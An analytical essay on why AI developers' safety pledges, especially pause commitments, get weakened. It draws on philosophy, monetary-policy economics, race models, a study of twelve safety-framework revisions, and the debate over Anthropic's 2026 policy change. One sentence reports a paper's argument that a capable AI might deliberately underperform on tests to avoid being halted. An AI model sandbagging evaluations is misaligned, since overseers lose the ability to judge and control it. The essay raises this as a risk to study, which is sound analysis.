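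But Pettit adds that a group can pledge only its intentions, not its beliefs, because beliefs have to follow the evidence. Most safety frameworks therefore leave developers an obvious way out. A developer can pledge to pause if it judges a model too dangerous, but it can't pledge to go on judging the model dangerous. If the pause depends on the developer's own belief, the developer can still avoid it by saying it has changed its mind.

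Groups can also contradict themselves without any member doing so. Pettit's example has three people voting on two claims and on both together. It fits a pause decision closely. Suppose that a company has promised to pause if a model has crossed a threshold and its safeguards are inadequate:

| | Has the model crossed the threshold? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should the company pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
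| Director A | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's votes are consistent, yet the board as a whole accepts both grounds for pausing and votes against the pause. Pettit recommends that groups check each new vote against earlier ones and resolve any conflict. The board could do this by pausing or by reversing one of its other findings, but a reversal would require someone to argue that the model had not crossed the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. An earlier commitment is useful here, even though nobody's judgment has failed, because it stops the board from leaving the contradiction unresolved.

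Carol Rovane (2014) argues that rational unity always takes effort and will, in a single human life as much as in an organisation. On this view, P's directive is part of his effort to remain one agent through his episodes, and a company could make a similar effort by keeping its commitments.

The two cases still differ in what happens afterwards. P's mania ends, and he can then say whether he was right to bind himself. Competition between AI developers has no natural end. If a company drops its commitment, the staff who objected may leave and people who approve may replace them, until nobody at the company regrets the decision. It then makes little sense to ask which values the company will return to, but its critics can ask whether the decision serves the purpose it still professes, such as preventing catastrophic harm.

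The requirement that an override be temporary also has to be adapted for a company. P's doctors can let him go when he recovers, but a developer cannot wait until it has no competitors, so a pause has to end when the safeguards are good enough. The company also cannot have P's right to cancel his commitment whenever he has capacity, because its leaders always have capacity and could cancel theirs on the day of the decision.

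### Who gets hurt

P is the main person his directive protects, and Dworkin's appeal to living by one's own convictions depends on that. A company has no life of its own to shape, and the people who run it can live by their convictions without releasing a particular model.

Most of the people a safety framework protects have no say in the company. If one of OpenAI's models caused harm on the scale its framework is meant to prevent, few of the victims would be the company's executives or shareholders. The appeal to autonomy is therefore much weaker than in P's case. The main objection to overriding a competent refusal is also much weaker, because stopping a developer from releasing a dangerous model protects other people, while detaining P when he can still decide protects him from himself. Societies routinely restrain competent adults to protect others.

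A company's safety promise matters most when a model's danger is uncertain and informed people disagree about it. If the model is clearly too dangerous, others have good reason to stop it whether or not the company promised anything, and if it is clearly safe, there is little point in delaying it. When the danger is uncertain, the company may say that it now considers the risk acceptable. The people exposed to the risk can answer that the company promised not to take it without certain safeguards, and that they never agreed to let the company change the terms.

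Promises are meant to survive this sort of change of mind. *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People* (2018) gives the example of someone who has promised to pick up a friend. She must still do so even if she later decides that reading would be a better use of the afternoon. Only her friend can release her, as Schelling noted of promises in general. P, by contrast, wrongs nobody if he recovers and revokes his directive.

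The claim is strongest for people who acted on the promise. An engineer might have turned down another job because of a company's safety policy, or a legislator might have dropped a bill because the industry had agreed to limits. An apology would not restore what they gave up. People dispute whether anyone relied on Anthropic's policy in this way.

Most of the people at risk have never read a safety framework, so they did not rely on one. Their complaint is mainly about the danger, and they would have the same complaint against a developer that had promised nothing. The engineer and the legislator can also complain that the developer broke its promise, even though they may face no more danger than anyone else.

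A company can also limit what it owes by announcing from the start that it may amend its policy. People who read that warning cannot fairly claim they were promised it would never change. They can still expect the company to follow the policy while it is in force, and to give them enough notice of a change to respond. If an amendment takes effect the day the company publishes it, the engineer has no time to look for another job and the legislator has no time to revive the bill.

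Concern for outsiders is not always a reason to keep the promise. P's doctors need to know that treatment will probably help him, and a developer needs similar evidence that a pause would help the people it is meant to protect. If a careless rival would release the same capability a month later, pausing might leave those people no safer, or even worse off. They might then prefer to let the company out of its promise.

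But the choice to waive the commitment would belong to the public, which has no simple way to make it. Leaders who waive it on the public's behalf may be right about what people would want. They are also excusing themselves from a commitment they find hard to keep, as Schelling's vow-maker does.

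## When does a fixed rule do better than judgment on the day?

A fixed rule may hold back a safe model, but without the rule, leaders may release a dangerous one. Economists have studied this kind of trade-off since the 1970s, mainly in central banks, which promise to keep inflation low and are later tempted to let it rise.

### Rules and discretion

Economists call case-by-case decision-making "discretion," and until 1977 it seemed better than any rule. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* explains that officials with discretion could always adopt a desirable policy. They could also respond to surprises, which a fixed rule would not let them do.

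This argument leaves out the effect of people's expectations, as Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, the government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, and it doesn't want to pay for dams. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost. People foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for the dams. If people had believed the government would never pay, they wouldn't have built there.

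The government does badly even though nobody is weak-willed or mistaken. It makes the best choice available at each moment, but other people act on what they expect it to do. As Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* puts it, policymakers are not playing a "game against nature". The problem doesn't require a greedy government or citizens with conflicting goals. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that it can arise even in a society of identical households.

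An AI developer can face the same problem. If investors and customers expect it to release its next model whatever the safety tests show, they will sign contracts and build data centres on that assumption. If the model then proves dangerous, pausing will cost much more than if they had left room for a delay. So a developer may need a rule that investors and customers believe it will follow, even if its leaders will judge well on the day.

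Distorted judgment is a separate reason for a rule. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) consider someone deciding how much freedom to leave herself over her savings. She wants some freedom because she expects to learn things later that should affect how much she spends, but she also expects to be tempted to overspend. They find that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. A developer could similarly fix a minimum set of safeguards, or a minimum delay, and leave its leaders free to be more cautious.

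A minimum can still be too strict in an emergency. Economists have also studied central banks whose rules can be broken, but with a penalty. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though using it would harm the government. In ordinary times, dismissal isn't worth that harm, so the banker can hold inflation down. In an extreme crisis it would be, so the banker gives in to the government to avoid being dismissed. The more dismissal would harm the government, the worse a crisis has to be before the banker gives in.

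However, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argue in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that the serious consequences of going back on a strong commitment are a key reason policymakers avoid making one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a model has crossed a capability threshold and has a 0.2 chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and the developer continues, the harm is a loss of 100. If it is safe, continuing causes no loss. Pausing prevents the harm but causes a loss of 10 whether or not the model is dangerous.

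A developer that never pauses has a 0.2 probability of losing 100, which is an average loss of 20. Always pausing results in a loss of 10, so a developer without further information should pause.

Now add a test that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad test result | 18 | 8 | 26 |
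| Good test result | 2 | 72 | 74 |

After a bad result, the chance that the model is dangerous is 18 in 26, or about 69 per cent, so the expected loss is 69.2 from continuing and 10 from pausing. After a good result, the chance of danger is 2 in 74, and the expected loss from continuing is only 2.7. Leaders with sound judgment therefore pause after a bad result and continue after a good one. Out of every 100 models, they pause 26, which adds an average loss of 2.6 per model, and let two dangerous ones through, which adds another 2. The total is 4.6 per model, less than half the loss from always pausing.

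Suppose instead that a rival is close behind and investors are impatient, so pausing feels to the leaders like a loss of 80, though the actual loss is still 10. After a bad result, the expected loss from going on is 69.2, which is less than 80, so they go on. They also go on after a good result, so the test no longer affects what they do, even if they understand it perfectly. Their average loss is 20.

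The fixed rule is therefore worse than sound judgment and better than distorted judgment. If a board thinks its leaders will judge soundly with probability *p*, leaving the decision to them has an expected loss of 4.6*p* + 20(1 − *p*). This is less than 10, the loss from always pausing, only if *p* is above about 0.65. So a board that sees more than about a 35 per cent chance of distortion this severe should prefer always pausing.

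A fixed rule can do better than judgment on the day even if leaders might break it. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, model central banks that make the best plan they can and then break it with a fixed probability. If the distorted leaders in this example had a 50% chance of keeping a rule to pause, the average loss would be 15, which is still lower than with no rule.

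### Charging for going on

The developer could instead agree to pay a penalty of 40 whenever it goes on past the threshold. After a bad result, the penalty raises the leaders' loss if they go on from 69.2 to 109.2. That is more than the 80 they feel they would lose by pausing, so they pause. After a good result, the penalty raises the loss from 2.7 to only 42.7, so they go on. They make the same choices as leaders with sound judgment. Any penalty between about 11 and 77 would have this effect. They would never pause if the penalty were smaller and would always pause if it were larger.

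The developer still pays the penalty after every good result, which comes to 29.6 on average. If the money goes to someone who can use it, such as a public research fund, it isn't lost overall, and the overall loss is 4.6, the same as with sound judgment. But if the penalty destroys something valuable, such as by leaving expensive chips idle, the overall loss is 34.2. Even the smallest penalty that works would bring the overall loss to nearly 13 if it were wasted, so always pausing would be better.

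The best arrangement can include wasteful penalties, or "money-burning". Ambrus and Egorov (2013) showed this in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, where they also corrected two results in the savings paper.

If outsiders could see the test result, they could penalize the developer only for continuing after a bad one. The leaders would then pause after every bad result and never incur the penalty, so it wouldn't matter whether the penalty was wasteful. If-then commitments have a similar aim, but a company that designs the test and decides what counts as a bad result can avoid both the pause and the penalty.

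### If a rival would cause the harm anyway

The calculation so far assumes that pausing always prevents the harm. Suppose instead that when a developer pauses on a dangerous model, rivals cause the same harm anyway with probability *r*. Always pausing then has an expected loss of 10 + 20*r*, because the original harm of 20 returns with probability *r*. Pausing only after a bad result has an expected loss of 4.6 + 18*r*, because 18 of the 26 models it stops are dangerous. Never pausing still has an expected loss of 20.

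| Chance that rivals cause the harm anyway (*r*) | Always pause | Pause after a bad result | Never pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 15 | 9.1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 13.6 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 18.1 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 20.8 | 20 |

Always pausing beats the distorted leaders' judgment only if *r* is below 0.5. After a bad result, however, pausing is better than going on as long as *r* is below about 0.86, because the loss is 10 + 69.2*r* from pausing and 69.2 from going on. Above that, even leaders with sound judgment should go on despite a bad result.

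Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise, arguing that the least careful companies would otherwise set the pace. In effect, it was claiming that *r* is high. In this example, an *r* of 0.6 would justify dropping a rule to pause at every threshold, but not ignoring a bad test result.

Competition also raises the penalty needed to make the distorted leaders pause after a bad result. At an *r* of 0.5, the penalty would have to be above about 45, so the original 40 would no longer work.

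Leaders may also misjudge *r*, and the mistake can look public-spirited. Suppose that after a bad result they estimate *r* at 0.9 when it is really 0.3. They continue, believing that a pause would protect nobody. The expected loss from continuing is 69.2, compared with 30.8 from pausing.

*r* also depends on how long the pause lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a leading developer whose rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In that case, *r* would be low for a three-month pause but could be close to 1 for a two-year pause. So a developer that rejects an indefinite pause because of competition has not shown that it should reject a short one.

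### Promises that depend on rivals

A unilateral commitment, like Anthropic's original promise, holds whatever rivals do, while a conditional one applies only if rivals also act, usually by pausing themselves. A conditional commitment can reduce *r* by giving rivals a reason to pause.

To see how, imagine two developers with equally risky models and no test. If either goes on, both face an expected harm of 20. Pausing costs 10. The table shows what one of them pays:

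| | Rival pauses | Rival goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 10 | 30 |
| Developer goes on | 20 | 20 |

Each developer does best by doing what the other does. A developer that unilaterally promises to pause could lose 30 if the other doesn't pause. It can avoid this risk by promising to pause only if the other does. Each has reason to keep that promise once it can see the other keeping it.

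The promise is harder to keep if a developer can gain by breaking it. Suppose getting ahead of a paused rival is worth 15. A developer that continues while the other pauses then loses only 5, less than the 10 it would lose by pausing. Each is tempted to continue, and if both do, each loses 20. To remove the temptation, they would need a penalty of more than 5 for breaking the promise.

Some AI executives have described their position as the first of these cases. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join, and he said, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with these remarks. In its model of two firms, when the danger is low compared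 with the profits, each firm races whatever its rival does. When the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops.

In one illustration, if the model's unit of time is a year, stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current annual profit, racing forever about 1.2 times, and stopping alone beside a rival that never stops about 0.7 times. These figures assume extreme danger, with a disaster more likely than not within a year of racing. A firm that stops first therefore risks little and may gain a lot. If its rival would learn of the stop immediately, the firm should stop first as long as it sees more than about a 5 per cent chance that the rival will respond sensibly.

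Delay and distrust can still keep both firms racing. If each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, never stopping can be the best response to a rival that never stops. Learning sooner usually helps, but it can also backfire. When two firms have agreed to stop on the same day, each may prefer to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and faster confirmation reduces what a firm loses by waiting.

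That model doesn't let a firm restart once it has stopped, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or moving at the pace of safety research can sustain itself. In one illustration, a leader that slows down temporarily beside a rival that never slows earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had kept racing. If the rival also slows down once it has caught up, the leader does better by slowing. The danger is the same in both cases, so the leader's best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do.

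The firms can enforce this restraint themselves. Both keep to a safe pace, but if either speeds up, both race from then on. The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. A developer may keep its most capable models inside the company for months, building a lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh therefore argue that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an evaluator working inside the company.

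*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that countries face a similar problem, which gets worse as a pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing while the models stay the same, so a country that secretly resumes work can advance faster in the fifth year than in the first. Monitoring that was quick enough at the start may become too slow.

Some models add a punishment for breaking the promise. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), developers can agree in pairs to work safely. Either the partner or an outside institution punishes those who agree and then cheat, but not those who refuse to agree. Developers can therefore still take risks openly, while others can choose to work safely only if their partner agrees to do the same.

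### What one developer can do alone

Race models usually explain why a developer would want to continue despite understanding the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which cutting safety improves a competitor's chance of winning and encourages the others to do the same. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value. They conclude that commitment devices can help in some circumstances.

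Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how strong this incentive could be. In his main scenario, three laboratories race for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each laboratory will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the risk 33 times as much as the three would require if they decided together. In the worked example, pressure distorted the leaders' judgment, so they weighed the loss from pausing at eight times its true size. Gan's laboratories calculate correctly, but each bears only part of the risk and hopes to win the prize, so better judgment would not solve their problem. A penalty or a rule binding all three might.

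Gan also calculates what happens if one laboratory slows down alone. At first, all three put half their computing power into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one laboratory cuts this share almost to zero, the others cut theirs to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. If a common rule held all three to the same near-zero share, the chance would fall to 6 per cent. Slowing down alone achieves about 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would.

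On these figures, unilateral restraint reduces risk far less than joint restraint, but still substantially. The starting risk of 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not a measurement. The rivals' response also depends on the value of the prize. With a smaller prize, they might speed up when one competitor slows down.

A developer's position in the race matters too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, a front-runner that may be able to pause from a position of strength and a laggard that is tempted to cut corners to catch up. A unilateral promise therefore suits a clear leader better than a developer struggling to keep up.

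### What the example leaves out

The worked example assumes that everyone knows the possible outcomes in advance, but real rules have to cover cases their writers did not imagine. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) looks for fixed ways of dividing computing power that work tolerably well when nobody yet knows how productive safety research will be. It chooses the division with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from what a better-informed planner could have achieved. This guards against the possibilities included in the analysis, but not against one that nobody thought to include.

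A rule can adapt better if it limits the risk instead of prescribing what to do. One of the rules in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* caps the risk in any month and makes the developer slow down just enough to stay under the cap. But someone has to estimate that risk, and leaders under pressure may underestimate it.

The test in the example is also unbiased, meaning it is equally likely to be wrong about a dangerous model and a safe one. Suppose instead that it missed half the dangerous models but cleared 90 per cent of the safe ones. Leaders who trusted it would lose 11.8 on average, more than the 10 they would lose by always pausing. If they knew about the bias, they would pause even after a good result, because the chance of danger would still be about 12 per cent.

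A company that prefers lenient tests could bias the results, and so could the model itself. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that a highly capable AI system would benefit from appearing less capable if people would halt it once they knew how capable it was. A rule to pause after a bad test result would then give the system a reason to produce a good result.

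Finally, a pause can change what other people believe. Suppose *r* is 0.6, so that the loss is 22 from always pausing and 20 from never pausing. If the pause persuaded enough rivals to stop that *r* fell to 0.4, the loss from pausing would be only 18. A promise of restraint can also invite pressure. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how the United States might make commitments about its use of powerful AI, warns that adversaries might try to coerce the country into particular commitments.

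If a developer pauses at every threshold, rivals learn only that it keeps its rule. If it pauses only after a bad test, they also learn that it has found something worrying, possibly in a model much like their own.

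## How have developers changed their commitments, and with what justification?

A rule to pause can do some good even if leaders might break it, but AI developers can also rewrite the rule before it applies to them. The fullest evidence on how they do this comes from Zhu, who compared the published versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks in September 2026. Seven had issued more than one version.

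### What changed in twelve revisions

Zhu tracked 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, recording whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added each one. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the duty was (such as changing "must" to "may"), how much the company would disclose or what had to happen next. Tidying the wording would not count.

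The 75 per cent figure for weakened or removed commitments includes those moved to another document or a non-binding section, but excludes 173 new commitments. If the new ones are counted, the share falls to just under half of all changes. The table shows eight of the revisions.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes the company's account did not clearly identify |
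|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

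The last column matters because most people rely on the company's own account of the changes rather than comparing two long policies line by line. xAI published no announcement or list of changes. For the other companies, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64 per cent of material changes, they would not. That share falls to 30 per cent if mentioning the general kind of commitment counts as disclosure.

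Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that substantially sped up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version dropped that example and compared the pace only with "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The second kept only an optional provision for outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention this in its list of twelve changes.

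These figures give every change equal weight, so deleting one item from a list of required tests counts as much as deleting a promise to pause. A version of Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding. Zhu, who checked its work, had also written the coding rules and knew what results were expected.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments and largely agreed with Zhu about which ones had materially changed and how. Agreement about whether the company had disclosed a change was lower, below the level researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. The finding that companies loosen existing commitments more often than they tighten them is therefore better supported than the exact share of changes they did not disclose. The study also does not compare AI developers with other industries, which may revise their standards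 just as quietly.

### Anthropic's changes before 2026

Anthropic's 2023 promise applied whatever its competitors did, with one exception. According to GovAI, this exception at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

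In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define its tests for the next level of danger by the time it built models at the current level. It reasoned that dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels, and promised to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Anthropic made the next change much closer to the decision it affected. Its ASL-3 safeguards were for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and they included a security standard for preventing theft of the model's weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic decided that the standard need not stop sophisticated insiders. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time later that month.

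Anthropic explained that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't depend on anything discovered that spring. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some staff had thought the company was trying to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he considered unrealistic in the time available. When a company decides that a safeguard is unnecessary just before a deadline it probably could not have met, outsiders have reason to be suspicious, even if the company is right.

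### Withdrawing the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, which many outsiders had considered the point of the policy. Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Loosens Safety Pledge to Compete With Its AI Peers*, described the commitment as a pledge that if the company's tools outpaced its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

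Anthropic also turned two other commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. It had planned to protect its most capable models' weights against theft by states, and to make a full case for the safety of any model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. GovAI notes that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. For future safeguards, the old policy started with strict requirements that Anthropic could relax if competitors were careless. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with looser requirements and tightens them if competitors are careful or Anthropic has a clear lead.

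Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, research on its models' behaviour and government policy. Anthropic calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress towards them. It will also try not to make goals less ambitious just because it failed to reach them.

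Anthropic thought the old policy had partly worked. It had led staff to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and other developers had adopted similar frameworks, which later influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic had also expected that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which would persuade governments and rivals to act. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but the results didn't establish whether the models would help anyone make a weapon. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models appeared before the results were ready. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

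Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its later requirements. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them, but thought that would defeat the purpose.

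### Karnofsky's case

Karnofsky led the rewrite and gives the fullest defence of it, in a post that expresses his own views. He helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and one commenter complained that people were debating his arguments at length without mentioning his financial interest in the company.

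Karnofsky's most original argument is that the pause commitment distorted the judgments it depended on. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted the staff who assess risk to be able to call a model dangerous without shutting down much of the business.

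Rules that a company applies to itself have a weakness, because a developer that must pause after a bad test result has a reason to judge the result less severely. Anthropic dealt with this by removing the requirement to pause. It could instead have kept the requirement and asked someone else to judge the tests.

A commenter on the post also objected that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate danger, there is reason to doubt it can govern itself, and that without the commitment it is free to release the dangerous model. Karnofsky replied that feeling pressure doesn't show that a company's governance has failed, because people often feel pressure not to admit they were wrong. But the commercial pressure to release models remains. The new policy may make it easier for risk assessors to be honest, but also easier for the executives who read their reports to go ahead with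 a release.

Karnofsky also argues that a target works best when it is hard but achievable. The old policy had required Anthropic to make its models resist jailbreaks on weapons questions, which took work from many teams with other priorities. He doubts they would have done it without the requirement. The later security requirements had the opposite effect. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing or doing something almost as drastic. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste effort, or make small improvements and hope the thresholds were further off.

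Another justification concerns the effect of pausing alone. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot show that it is dangerous either. Anthropic entered this zone for biological weapons in May 2025 and was still in it more than nine months later, despite a well-funded trial. He thinks that a company that paused there would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that some rivals would use the pause to raise money and hire. A company is also more persuasive in proposing a general slowdown when it is ahead of its rivals.

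Like Anthropic's own argument about competitors, this is a better reason to reject a pause of years than one of weeks or months.

Karnofsky accepts that it might sometimes be right for a developer to pause alone, and he has a private document about when. But he would not turn that document into a commitment, because whether to pause depends on the political climate and on who would find the evidence convincing, and he has little confidence that he could specify these conditions in advance. A badly chosen commitment makes it harder to do the right thing later. It can also lead staff to satisfy the letter of a rule they think is pointless, and turn people against safety policies in general.

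That is a good reason not to write a rule for every circumstance, but a weak reason to avoid simpler rules. GovAI suggests some that Anthropic could have adopted whatever its rivals did. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or required board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Also, when a pause would be expensive, executives can easily misjudge the factors Karnofsky wants to leave open, such as how rivals and politicians would react.

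### The critics' case

Karnofsky complains that people treated the old policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way. Some also said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

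Part of the dispute concerns an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy. He pointed to a passage in large bold type in which Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures.

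After the withdrawal, Hubinger said critics had misunderstood him. He said he had been responding to a claim that the policy did not specify its lines, which it did, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never move them. He had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation. Because regulation now looked extremely unlikely, he thought people should put less faith in the policies.

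Habryka objected that the original question was when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and that citing a rule the company can change doesn't answer it. He imagined assuring a LessWrong user that the site's privacy policy plainly ruled out sharing private messages, then changing the policy a week later and sharing them. Hubinger's distinction between stating a line and promising to keep it is fair, but Anthropic used the word "commit", which people normally take to mean they can plan around the line.

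Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, defended the new policy and thought critics had taken Hubinger's comment out of context. But he conceded that the first version, and what many employees said about it in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments look much more "ironclad" than they were. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Thomas called this poor judgment that deserved criticism and said he shared the blame.

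A deeper objection, which Schelling made about vows, is that a promise its maker can cancel is not a promise. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could not revise the policy whenever it liked, since he started pushing for the change in February 2025 and it took a year of hard work. One commenter replied that this only makes the commitments inconvenient to revise. That inconvenience still has some value, because a rule that takes a year to change will outlast a short period of pressure, though the next change could be faster.

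Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep its word regardless of the consequences. According to Mowshowitz, essentially nobody argued that it should pause pointlessly just because it had promised to. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Both thought the company should lose some trust for breaking its promise. They treated the policy as a promise, which people may sometimes justifiably break but still have to answer for, rather than as a constraint that makes it impossible to choose differently later.

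Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz objects that the prospect of public anger enforced Anthropic's commitment. If outsiders judged only whether the new policy was sensible, the old commitment would have no more weight than a suggestion, and Anthropic would have gained little by making it.

### Did anyone rely on it?

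Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who studies AI risk, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict regulation. He thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that the commitments had also helped attract investors.

Thomas responded to each of these points in an exchange that Mowshowitz reprinted. He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but thought the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. He disagreed about regulation, because the voluntary commitments were supposed to show governments that such rules could work. He declined to discuss recent fundraising.

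Karnofsky guessed that the complaints contained some truth, but he was surprised to see so few specifics about who had promised what and who had made important plans based on those promises. He could not remember coming across such a case, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year.

Critics described how people had relied on the commitments. Ruben Bloom recalled employees justifying their work at a company in the AI race by citing first the supposed promise about the frontier and then the safety policy. Habryka described people who were keen to beat China to powerful AI. When he warned them that China would just steal the models, they replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. He also argued that much of the AI safety field had spent years on tests and if-then commitments when it could have lobbied for direct limits on AI development. He later accepted that he had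 overstated how much of the field's work the commitments had driven.

These accounts come mostly from private conversations, recalled by people who were unhappy with Anthropic. Given Thomas's concessions, it is hard to doubt that the company gained goodwill and some recruits from a promise that looked firmer than it was. The evidence that particular people lost something is much weaker. Nobody in the exchange named an engineer who took a job, or a legislator who dropped a bill, because Anthropic had promised to pause. Such people may exist, but they would have little reason to come forward, especially if they still worked at Anthropic.

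### Learning or distortion?

Anthropic has a case for being released from its 2023 promise if the people who wrote it would have made an exception for what the company has since learned. They would probably have made some allowance for the ambiguous tests. The company had expected it to be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and learned only in practice that a model could approach one for months without anyone being able to tell whether it had crossed. But this mainly shows that the trigger needed fixing. Anthropic had already shown one way to handle the uncertainty when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

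The security problem is harder to count as a discovery. Habryka says he repeatedly warned that no company could withstand state-backed hackers on such a schedule, and that Anthropic employees dismissed him. Karnofsky admits that he too thought this kind of protection unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the requirement anyway, expecting companies to object to what they couldn't do and hoping people would "figure something out" if the time came. So at least one person behind the idea foresaw this difficulty and chose to leave it for later.

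METR and Anthropic had both anticipated competition. METR wrote its 2023 escape clause for this problem, and Anthropic included the emergency exception in its first policy. A commenter on Karnofsky's post quoted a line from that policy that said other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. The people who wrote that line had considered the excuse and rejected it. They may have been wrong, but their successors were reversing a decision made with this situation in mind.

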